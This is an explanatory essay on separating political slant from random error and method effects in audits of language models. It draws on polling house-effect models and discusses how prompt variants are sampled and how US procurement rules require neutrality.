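# Separating directional slant from random error in political audits of language models

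## What slant and random error mean in a model audit

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on such models. A political audit tests where a model's answers fall between left and right. Academics, newspapers and AI companies run these audits, and they usually find that models are moderate or lean somewhat left.

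An audit normally produces a single number that combines slant, random error and method effects. Slant is the model's average departure, in one political direction, from a stated reference standard over a stated population of prompts. Random error is the variation that averages towards zero as the auditor adds questions, wordings or repeats. A method effect is a consistent shift caused by the test itself, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

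### How an audit works

The auditor first chooses the items, the political questions, statements or writing tasks to put to the model. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) uses 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters to parties, in seven European countries. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,221 bills from the US Congress, 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Unlike a home-made quiz, these sources contain items on which real parties, legislators, judges or voters have already taken positions, so the auditor can compare the model's answers with theirs.

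The wording of the prompt may also affect a model's answers. For the survey questions, Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a US voter and reply with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose". To test how much wording mattered, Ceron and colleagues had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of every statement, and native speakers wrote a negated version and an opposite one. A model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its negation. Ceron and colleagues also swapped the order of the answer options.

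The auditor sends the prompts and collects the answers. Sending a prompt once is called a run, and Ceron and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times. Some models refuse to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. The auditor has to count a refusal as neutral, as missing or as its own category, and the average depends on that choice.

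Scoring turns answers into numbers. This is easy with one-word answers. Aldahoul and colleagues gave +1 to the conservative response and −1 to the liberal one. Free-text answers need a judge, either a person or another model, to read them and give them a political score. When the Washington Post tested six chatbots in 2026, it sorted answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were exclusively left-leaning, compared with 7% from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last step is to average the scores or calculate a share like these. The items, answer format and scoring rule together make up the instrument.

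A chatbot may give different answers to the same question. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the first token drawn is "Support" rather than "Oppose", that settles the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one. Answers can still differ at zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. But Aldahoul and colleagues found high agreement between repeats at this setting, with a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

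Setting the temperature to zero removes noise but can make an audit overstate a model's slant. Suppose that at ordinary settings a model gives the right-wing answer to some question 70% of the time and the left-wing answer 30% of the time. If right-wing answers score 1 and left-wing answers score −1, its average score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At temperature zero it scores 1.0 on every run. If the audit is meant to describe the answers that users get, it overstates the score for this question by 0.6, and repeating the run will not reveal the error.

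### The parts of a score

Keep left at −1 and right at +1, and write $Y_{ijr}$ for the score of one answer, where $i$ is the item, $j$ the prompt variant (one wording among several that should mean the same) and $r$ the run. Then

$$Y_{ijr} = R + S + M + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

- $R$ is the reference standard, the score that counts as zero slant. It need not be the middle of the scale. When Aldahoul and colleagues put the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, the median voter landed near 0.30. A model at 0.30 matches the median voter and is still left of the midpoint between the two partisan groups.
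- $S$ is the slant, which is what the auditor wants to know. Negative means left.
- $M$ is the method effect. An extreme case turned up in the same work: a version of the model Mistral Nemo without chatbot training answered "Support" to every item when that option came first, and "Oppose" to every item when that came first. On a questionnaire where support is the left-wing answer exactly half the time, this habit would produce a perfect zero.
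- $a_i$ is the item deviation, the distance between the model's typical answer to this item and its average over all items. A model may lean left overall and still be tough on crime.
- $b_{ij}$ is the prompt deviation, the extra push from this particular wording of this item. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instruction, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 on a similar kappa scale. They read that as robust. It is also noticeably lower than the agreement between repeats of an identical prompt.
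- $e_{ijr}$ is run noise, the luck of the draw on one call.

The first three terms are the same in every answer. The last three are each a deviation from an average, so they average to zero over the whole population of items, wordings and runs.

Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Let the reference be 0.10, the slant −0.20 and the method effect −0.15. On one answer the item adds 0.30, the wording takes off 0.05 and the draw adds 0.10. The score is

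$$0.10 - 0.20 - 0.15 + 0.30 - 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.10$$

which is exactly the reference. Anyone who judged the model by this answer would see no lean at all. Over many items, wordings and runs the last three terms wash out, the average settles at −0.25, and subtracting the reference gives −0.35. The auditor reports a left lean of 0.35 when the slant is 0.20.

The auditor cannot tell slant from a method effect using these data, because $S$ and $M$ enter the equation only as a sum. A slant of −0.20 with a method effect of −0.15 produces the same scores as a slant of −0.35 with no method effect. Extra runs shrink only the run noise, so a thousand runs of one question give a precise estimate of the model's answer to that question alone. The auditor needs new wordings to average out $b$ and new items to average out $a$.

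### Why a large audit can be precise and wrong

The standard error describes how much an average would typically move if the auditor repeated the audit with a fresh sample of the same kind. For $n$ independent scores with standard deviation $s$ it is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so four times the data halves it. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the quantity that the average estimates.

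The standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The smallest number of questions that fits all the percentages The Decoder gives for the Post's test is 30. If the Post asked each model 30 questions, the standard error on GPT-5.5's 80% is 7.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%. That interval is wide, but it is so far above Gemini's 7% that chance is not a serious explanation for the gap between the two models.

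In the equation above, the quantity that the average estimates is $R + S + M$. The interval accounts for the random terms but not for the method effect.

Mean squared error counts both kinds of mistake. It is the average squared distance between the estimated slant, $\hat{S}$, and the true one:

$$E[(\hat{S} - S)^2] = (E[\hat{S}] - S)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{S})$$

Mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Each error is the sum of two parts, the estimate minus its long-run average and that average minus the truth. The first part averages to zero and the second is constant, so the cross term disappears when we square the sum and take the average. If the auditor knows the reference exactly, the bias here is $M$ and the variance is the standard error squared.

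The same invented model has a true slant of −0.20, a method effect of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.6 between scores. The intervals below are centered on −0.35, the average estimate.

| Independent items | Standard error | 95% interval for the slant | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.10 | −0.55 to −0.15 | 0.0325 |
| 400 | 0.03 | −0.41 to −0.29 | 0.0234 |
| 3,600 | 0.01 | −0.37 to −0.33 | 0.0226 |

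Of the three audits' intervals, only the smallest audit's contains the true slant, and the largest audit's misses it by a wide margin. Using a hundred times as many items reduces the mean squared error by less than a third, because almost all of the remaining error is the square of the method effect. Pollsters have long dealt with a similar problem called the house effect, the consistent difference between one firm's results and the quantity all firms try to measure.

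Real audits produce such gaps. Among the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative when asked to vote on bills as a member of Congress, and one of the most liberal when asked to answer survey questions as a voter. Run noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because repeated runs agreed closely across the models. But the role, the items and the scoring all changed between the two tests. GLM 5 Turbo may have different slants on the two populations of prompts, or one of the tests may have skewed its result. More runs of either test would not show which explanation is correct.

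### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the difference between what a method gives on average and the truth. In politics and the press, it means a lean toward one side. An unbiased estimate of a left-leaning model will, on average, show a left lean. If an audit puts such a model at zero, the cause is statistical bias, random error, or both. Using "slant" for the political sense and "bias" for the statistical one avoids confusion.

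Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because, they argue, bias is a departure from a truth, and political neutrality has no clear definition, so political bias can't have one either. They instead study "ideology", by which they mean a pattern of expressed positions. This is a good objection to an audit that never states the reference point it measures from. It is weaker once the auditor names one, such as the median voter, because distance from the median voter is well defined whether or not that voter is neutral.

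Even a correct average omits how a model's answers vary. Suppose one model gives four answers that score −1, +1, −1 and +1, while another gives four that score 0. Both average zero, but the variance is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, a difference users would notice. It also matters whether the answers vary between runs of the same question or between topics. If the first model flips between runs of the same question, it has no stable position. If it is consistently left-wing on health care and right-wing on policing, its average is still zero, but a user who asks about policing gets the right-wing answer every time.

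Some models lean left on some issues and right on others. Ceron and colleagues found that larger models favoured environmental protection and the welfare state but also law and order, usually a right-wing cause. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. They argue that models that look moderate overall often do so because their positions offset each other. In their own survey results, however, the offsetting looks lopsided. About half of all positions, counting every model on every issue, were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

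They also computed the variance of each model's 46 survey answers, which averaged 0.60, against 0.79 for the median voter. But when every answer is +1 or −1, the variance equals 1 minus the square of the mean, so it adds no information to the mean (a variance of 0.60 corresponds to a mean about 0.63 away from zero). Because a two-option format has no moderate answer, it cannot distinguish the alternating model from the moderate one, but graded answers can. The issue-by-issue breakdown is the better evidence here.

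### Where the distinction matters now

Press audits disagree about the political slant of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right. In the Post's test, Grok gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones, even though Musk has promoted it as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots. The two audits used different questions and scoring rules, and possibly different versions of Grok. The size of Forum AI's sample is not a reason to trust its result over the Post's.

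In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI" in the federal government, which made neutrality a condition for federal purchases of language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives agencies instructions for applying the order. Models must be truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers to favor an ideology. Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them, but auditors cannot determine intent from a score.

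Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The memo does not set a test, reference standard or tolerance. Agencies may ask vendors for the results and methods of the vendors' own bias evaluations, which Hickok (2026) criticised as vendor self-evaluation.

The newest contract language is softer. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, has been in effect since October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government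 keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs.

That last duty is hard to meet without an estimate of random error. Say a model scores −0.20 before an update and −0.26 after it, each with an independent standard error of 0.03. The difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.042$, so chance alone could produce a shift of 0.06. A method effect that the update leaves unchanged cancels in the subtraction, but it can still distort an agency's assessment of whether the model was neutral in the first place.

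## How pollsters estimate house effects and what carries over to models

Pollsters, like people who audit language models, have to separate consistent errors from random ones. Unlike auditors, they can eventually compare their estimates with an election result, which shows how far off each firm was and in which direction. Much of what they have learned carries over to models, except the step that relies on that comparison.

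### Jackman's model of an Australian campaign

Many later analysts build on the model in Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005). The paper covers Australia's 2004 campaign, using 66 polls that five firms published between mid-June and the election on 9 October, with more than 72,000 interviews in total. Australians rank the candidates, so a vote for a small party usually ends up with either Labor or the Coalition, the centre-right alliance then in government. Jackman models the Coalition's share of this two-way vote.

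Different firms put the Coalition anywhere from 42% to 54%, a wider range than its actual results in 22 elections since 1949 (46.8% to 56.9%). Opinion had not changed that much in a few months. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the poll results, while a curve over time alone accounted for about 1%.

In the model, each poll result is a sum of three parts:

$$y_i = \theta_{t} + \delta_{j} + \varepsilon_i$$

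Here $y_i$ is the result of poll $i$, $\theta_t$ is true support for the Coalition on the day of the poll, $\delta_j$ is the house effect of the firm that ran it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error, whose size follows from the number of people the firm interviewed. True support follows a random walk, meaning that today's support is yesterday's plus a small random step:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \omega^2)$$

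The last expression means that the steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\omega$, which Jackman capped at one percentage point a day. He needs the random walk because the campaign had 114 days and only 66 polls, and it lets him estimate a day without a poll from the days around it.

Suppose true support for the Coalition is 52%, a firm's house effect is −3 points, and this week's sampling error is +1 point. The firm publishes 50%. Nobody can tell from that one number how much of the error is house effect and how much is luck. But if ten of the firm's polls average 3 points below other firms' polls from the same weeks, luck is a poor explanation, because sampling errors vary in sign and tend to cancel across polls, leaving the house effect in the average.

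The Coalition won 52.74% of the two-way vote. Jackman fixed the last day's $\theta$ at that value to estimate the house effects in the table below. A negative number means the firm understated the Coalition's share. The last column gives the values he would have found by assuming instead that the five house effects average zero.

| Firm | Main method | House effect (points) | 95% interval | If the average were zero |
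|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.8 | +2.9 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −2.1 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Online | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −2.9 |
| Average | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 | 0 |

(The published figures are rounded, so the last column doesn't sum exactly to zero.)

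A house effect combines the effects of several features of a poll. The online poll did worst, but its respondents also chose themselves, so the data cannot separate the effect of polling online from that of self-selection. The method effect of an audit's instrument likewise combines the effects of several features that the audit's data cannot separate.

### Why the model needs an anchor

Add 2 points to true support on every day of the campaign, and take 2 points off every firm's house effect. The predicted poll results stay exactly as they were, and so they do for any constant $c$:

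$$(\theta_t + c) + (\delta_j - c) = \theta_t + \delta_j$$

The random walk doesn't help, because it restricts only the change from one day to the next, which stays the same if you add a constant to every day. The polls therefore determine the differences between firms (Morgan is 5 points below Galaxy whatever $c$ is) and the shape of the trend, but not its level. Jackman writes that "the model unravels" without the election result.

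The failure is easy to miss because the software may still return an answer. Jackman used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing any data. His prior for each house effect was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Without the election result, that prior almost entirely determines the level. The average of five such house effects has a prior standard deviation of $7.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 3.4$ points, so the 95% interval for the average would be roughly ±6.6 points and would stay about that wide however many polls the firms published.

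During a campaign there is no election result to use, so the usual substitute is the zero-average assumption, which holds that the house effects of all the firms average zero. The polls are then right collectively even though each firm is off. The reasoning is that for every firm biased towards one party, another is biased towards the other, as explained in rafalab's *Hierarchical Models*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. Jackman made this assumption in a pre-election version of the paper, but the election result contradicted it. The average house effect was about −2.8 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

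The assumption would have preserved the gaps between firms but hidden how far each firm was from the true level of support. Galaxy was almost exactly right but would have appeared to overstate the Coalition's support by nearly 3 points. Newspoll, which understated it by 2.9 points, would have appeared exactly right. Estimated support on election day would have been about 49.9%, a narrow loss, although the Coalition won comfortably.

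Jackman returned to the problem during the 2012 American presidential race. His poll average had relied on the zero-average assumption, which he relaxed in HuffPost's *Converting a Poll Average to a Forecast*. He instead assumed that the average house effect is zero across elections but uncertain in any one of them, with a 95% range nearly 10 points wide, based on past errors in poll averages. This change alone lowered Barack Obama's estimated chance of winning Ohio from 97% to 71%.

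### The error that all firms share

One campaign with five firms is weak evidence that polls tend to err in the same direction. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor in the United States between 1998 and 2014. The polls were all from the final three weeks before an election, when opinion had little time left to change.

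The root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, was about 3.5 percentage points. A poll of 800 people typically has a stated 95% margin of ±3.5 points, which corresponds to a root mean square error of only about 1.8, so real errors were about twice as large as the stated margins implied. The 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

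Across all the elections, the errors centred on roughly zero, so the polls favoured neither party overall. The large misses may have occurred because individual polls are noisier than firms admit, or because the polls in each election miss together, towards the Democrats in one race and towards the Republicans in another. Averaging the polls within each election helps to distinguish these explanations, because it reduces noise but not a shared error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also simulated unbiased polls with twice the ordinary sampling variance. The real averages were still further from the election results than the simulated ones, so extra noise could not account for the misses.

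Their model for poll $i$ of election $r$ is

$$y_i \sim N(p_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_i) = \mathrm{logit}(v_r) + \alpha_r + \beta_r t_i$$

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1 - p_i)}{n_i} + \tau_r^2$$

The Republican candidate's two-party share is $y_i$ in the poll and $v_r$ in the election. The logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Near an even race, 0.04 on the logit scale is about one percentage point. The term $\alpha_r$ is the election-day error shared by all polls of the election, and $\beta_r$ lets that error differ for polls taken $t_i$ days earlier. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the ordinary sampling variance for $n_i$ respondents plus $\tau_r^2$, which accounts for any additional variation.

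Ignoring direction, the shared error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.2 in presidential races. When the researchers fitted the model to simulated polls with no shared error, they got about 0.2, so the method itself produces very little of the shared error. They suggest that polling errors are shared because firms struggle to reach the same people, rely on similar guesses about who will vote, and make similar corrections afterwards. Errors in different races in the same state were also correlated, at 0.39 to 0.50.

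Pooling polls reduces random error but doesn't remove an error the polls share. Jackman gives the example of one poll with 53% from 1,400 people and another with 50% from 2,500. Weighting each by its precision gives 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls. If both firms' figures are 2 points too low, the pooled figure is also 2 points too low, but its narrower margin makes it look more reliable.

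### Where bias ends and variance begins

The equations above have no term for the polling firm, so house effects end up in the variance, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out. They also note that bias and variance cannot be perfectly separated. An analyst who gives each firm its own term will report more bias and less variance from the same polls.

Suppose that all polls of an election share an error of 2 points. Half come from a firm whose polls run 1 point higher than that, half from a firm whose polls run 1 point lower, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 2 points. An analyst who ignores the firms finds a squared bias of $2^2 = 4$ and a variance of $1 + 4 = 5$. An analyst who models them finds biases of 3 and 1, whose squares average 5, and a variance of 4. The mean squared error is 9 in both cases, because modeling the firms only moves one unit from variance to squared bias.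 The error common to all the polls is still 2 points. A post in *Survey Statistics*, a series on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the general form of this result.

Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 study, agrees in the comments there that doubling the stated margin is a poor general rule, because a very large poll can miss by many times its stated margin.

Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, did include a term for each firm when they adapted the model to 5,240 German polls from 1994 to 2021. The house effects were small compared with the error that all firms shared, which averaged about 1.5 points per party and reached 3.2 for the Christian Democrats, whom every firm badly overestimated in 2005. The Australian firms in Jackman's table disagreed far more, but the shared part still makes up about three-fifths of their average squared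 house effect. Agreement between firms is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### House effects that change, and anchors that age

Comparing polls with a later election result also has a weakness, because voters can change their minds in between. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, combined Jackman's random walk with the approach of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues. They treat the election as a single "peek" at otherwise hidden opinion. A poll taken $t$ days early can miss the result because of its own scatter, which has variance $\tau^2$, or because opinion moved, which adds $t\gamma^2$ to the variance, where $\gamma$ is the typical daily movement. Early polls therefore get less weight when opinion is volatile. They conclude that earlier estimates of the shared error were too extreme by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races,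 because real changes of opinion had been counted as polling error.

House effects can also change over time. Free Range Stats' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) adds one extra term per party to its model for Reid Research's 2017 polls, because the firm began drawing a quarter of its sample online that year. The change of method appears to have raised the firm's figure for the National Party by about 1.5 points, though anything from 0 to 3 is plausible. The model can estimate this shift because the date of the change is known and the other firms' house effects are held constant.

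Letting a house effect drift every day is riskier. When the Australian blog Mark the Ballot (2012) tried it, the drifting term absorbed all the volatility in the model and moved with outliers. The same post defends biased polls by arguing that a watch that always runs five minutes slow is more useful, once you know about it, than one that wanders unpredictably around the right time. By the same argument, a political questionnaire with a large but stable method effect can work well for tracking changes in a language model.

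De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli (2022), in *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, use no anchor. They studied how much firms differed from each other in Italian polls from 2006, 2008 and 2013, which doesn't require knowing the true level of support. They explicitly define their trend as true support plus an unknown bias common to all firms. In 2013 the spread between firms narrowed for three of the parties as the election approached. Voters may have been making up their minds, or firms may have been adjusting their numbers towards everyone else's. If firms were adjusting their numbers, the polls would be closer together but no more accurate.

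*The Economist*'s forecasting model has separate terms for the polling firm, the interview method and the population sampled, along with errors shared across polls. In *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025) tested how much the forecast depends on the assumption that the shared error is centred on zero, which polls alone cannot confirm. They reran the 2016 forecast from two weeks before the vote and moved that centre by about one point. This shifted many forecast electoral votes from one candidate to the other, and they conclude that a headline claim such as an "80%+ chance" of victory can be highly sensitive to the assumption.

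Jackman proposed carrying the anchor over from the last election by using his 2004 house effects to correct polls in the next campaign. The evidence for this is poor, at least for the bias that pollsters share. G. Elliott Morris tested it on American Senate polls since 1998 in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers (2026). A one-point lean towards the Democrats over the previous four election cycles was associated with a 0.57-point lean in the next, with a standard error of 0.38. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.3, so the data from fourteen elections are consistent with anything from no carry-over to full carry-over. Correcting the final polls for past bias would have made them worse in 10 of the 14 cycles.

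Firm-specific leans may last longer, though the Italian results are mixed. Compared with other firms, SWG overstated the Northern League and understated Silvio Berlusconi's party in all three elections, while two other firms showed no consistent pattern.

### Models as houses

To apply all this to language models, an auditor can treat each model as a polling firm. Every model answers the same items, and the average score of model $m$ is

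$$\bar{Y}_m = (R + M) + S_m + \text{noise}$$

with the reference standard $R$ and the method effect $M$ as before, and $S_m$ for the model's slant. The sum $R + M$ stands where true support stood in Jackman's model, and the slant stands where the house effect stood. Pollsters usually estimate house effects in order to remove them, whereas here the house effect is the thing the auditor is after.

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes both $R$ and $M$ if the instrument shifts both scores by the same amount. The auditor can therefore measure the gap between two models without deciding what counts as neutral. But to say where either model stands, the auditor needs an anchor or the zero-average assumption.

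Say three models score −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10, with a reference of zero and no method effect. All three lean left. Their average is −0.20, and an auditor who assumes that slants average zero will subtract it from each:

| Model | Score | Slant if the three average zero | Slant if all four average zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
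| D | −0.60 | not in the audit | −0.30 |

With three models, B becomes neutral and C becomes right-leaning. Adding a fourth model with a score of −0.60 moves A, B and C another 0.10 to the right, though none of their answers has changed. The gap between A and C stays at 0.20. An auditor who ranks chatbots on such a scale can defend the order, but whether C "leans right" depends on which other models were in the test.

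This mistake is likely with real models because many of them score on the same side. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that language models aligned more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application, and that the larger models did so most strongly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise places larger models mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of a political map. The lopsided survey results of Aldahoul and colleagues also fit this pattern. An auditor who assumed a zero average would remove this shared lean from the estimates.

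The pattern could come from the questionnaire rather than a shared slant, because models that answer the same kind of questionnaire share its method effect. That effect can't be separated from the models' average slant using the scores alone. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all changed the models' positions.

### Instruments and judges as houses

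The auditor can also turn the design around and measure one model with several instruments. Each instrument $k$ is now a polling firm with its own house effect, the method effect $M_k$:

$$\bar{Y}_k = (R + S) + M_k + \text{noise}$$

Using several instruments on one model is closer to real polling, since they all imperfectly measure the same quantity. The approach also works for judges, if several score the same answers and each has an offset. Suppose a model scores −0.35 on an agree-or-disagree questionnaire, −0.20 when voting on bills, and −0.05 on free-text answers. If method effects average zero, the model's position is −0.20 and the three method effects are −0.15, 0 and +0.15. If all three instruments also shift scores 0.10 to the left, the model's position is −0.10, but the observed scores are the same.

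As in polling, what the auditor samples determines which errors count as bias and which as variance, and so whether more data would help. With a single questionnaire, the method effect is a fixed error. With twenty questionnaires from twenty independent teams, the differences between their method effects become scatter, which adding more questionnaires would reduce further. The error common to all of them would remain. An auditor who wants to shrink the consistent part of the error should therefore add different kinds of instrument before adding more items to the current one.

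The best design combines the two and gives every model every instrument:

$$\bar{Y}_{mk} = R + S_m + M_k + G_{mk} + \text{noise}$$

The new term, $G_{mk}$, covers cases where an instrument affects one model differently from the rest. Suppose models A, B and C move from −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10 on the questionnaire to −0.15, −0.05 and +0.05 on the bills. All three shift by 0.15, so the instruments differ by a constant and the auditor can correct for it. If A had moved right and C left, no single correction would work. GLM 5 Turbo looks like such a case, since its results on bills and survey questions are opposite. The same problem occurs in polling, where SWG made opposite errors on two right-wing parties.

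Even the combined design can't determine the zero point, because the auditor can add 0.10 to every $S_m$, subtract 0.10 from every $M_k$ and get the same scores. This is true even with a hundred averages from ten models and ten instruments.

### What fails to carry over

An election result gives pollsters a benchmark that they don't have to choose and that measures exactly what the polls were about. No event reveals a language model's true slant in this way. An auditor can compare models with people or institutions whose positions are on record, but someone must first decide that this is the right comparison. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) uses the votes of members of parliament.

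Elections also give polling firms strong reasons to notice and correct a lasting lean, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues think is why errors centre on zero in the long run. The zero-average assumption fails in single elections, but that long-run record supports it. Language models have no such record. An auditor also can't simply copy Jackman's 2012 solution, which assumes an average of zero but allows for uncertainty around it. If the uncertainty about the average slant of models A, B and C has a standard deviation of 0.15, then C's slant is +0.10 give or take 0.29, a range that includes a clear lean in either direction. The 0.15 is also a guess, whereas Jackman could look up how far poll averages had missed in past elections.

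Models also resemble each other more than an auditor might hope. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. The slants of $m$ models are then correlated, and adding models doesn't bring their average to zero. If slants scatter around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

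$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}}$$

If $\sigma = 0.20$ and the models are independent, the average of twenty slants would typically be within about 0.045 of zero, so assuming a zero average would do little harm. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, that distance grows to 0.145, and even an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 0.141. The same applies to judges, so five judge models that share most of their training data are closer to one independent judge than to five.

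Finally, companies can change a chatbot without telling anyone. Jackman contacted all five polling firms to confirm that their procedures had stayed the same during the campaign, and Free Range Stats knew when Reid Research had gone partly online. An auditor who tests a chatbot through its public website may not know whether June's version is still running in July, so scores from the two months may have different house effects. Dated versions help where a developer offers them. Otherwise, the auditor can repeat a fixed set of items at regular intervals and look for jumps in the scores, since any constant effect of the method cancels out when the scores are compared.

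The judge also has to stay constant, but it is often a commercial model that gets updated. If a chatbot's average moves from −0.20 to −0.10 between two rounds, either the chatbot or the judge may have changed. The auditor can check by keeping the old answers and having the current judge score them again. If their new average differs from the old one by more than the judge's usual run-to-run variation, the judge has changed.

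## Sampling prompts and measuring paraphrase variance

Slant is an average over a population of prompts, so the auditor has to say which prompts belong to it. Small wording changes can reverse a single answer. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, two versions of one statement. The model disagreed that "innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures", but agreed when the statement said that someone who has committed no crime need not be anxious about them.

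### Defining the population

The auditor defines the population by listing the features of a prompt that may vary, the options for each feature, and how often each option should occur. Debevc and colleagues, in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied eight features when they gave models the Political Compass, a popular online quiz with 62 statements:

| Feature of the prompt | Number of options |
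|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory text (none, or one of five disclaimers) | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or answer options first | 2 |
| Style of answer labels (such as A–D or 1–4) | 4 |
| Order of the answer options and their labels | 4 |
| Short or long description of a political persona | 2 |
| Wording of that description | 5 |

The last two features apply only when the prompt tells the model to adopt a persona, such as a left-wing libertarian. There are 134,400 possible combinations with a persona and 13,440 without one.

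This design weights every language equally, which suits a study of how language affects the test but not an estimate of what a typical user sees. If a model scores −0.30 in English and −0.10 in Slovenian, the equal-weight average is −0.20. For a service whose users write in English 95% of the time and in Slovenian otherwise, the average weighted by usage is −0.29.

Prompt variants should also ask the same question. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried ten openings, one of them blank. Some asked for the model's opinion, others asked it to decide whether the statement was true, and one asked for a rating from 1 to 5. A person can think that the rich pay too much tax without regarding this as a matter of fact, so these openings ask somewhat different questions. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also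 used ten openings, but all of them were close to "What is your opinion on the following proposition". The first set will probably produce more variation in answers, even from the same models.

### Writing variants and checking their meaning

Auditors usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and then people check them. Ceron and colleagues asked native speakers to read a sample of 60, and the readers found them all correct. Finding no errors in a random sample of 60 is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a rewording and a political reversal of each of their 89 statements. One of the researchers checked all 178 and found two failures, which GPT-4 then fixed. Because GPT-4 was also one of the models they tested, they repeated the analysis with a different model as the writer, and the results barely changed.

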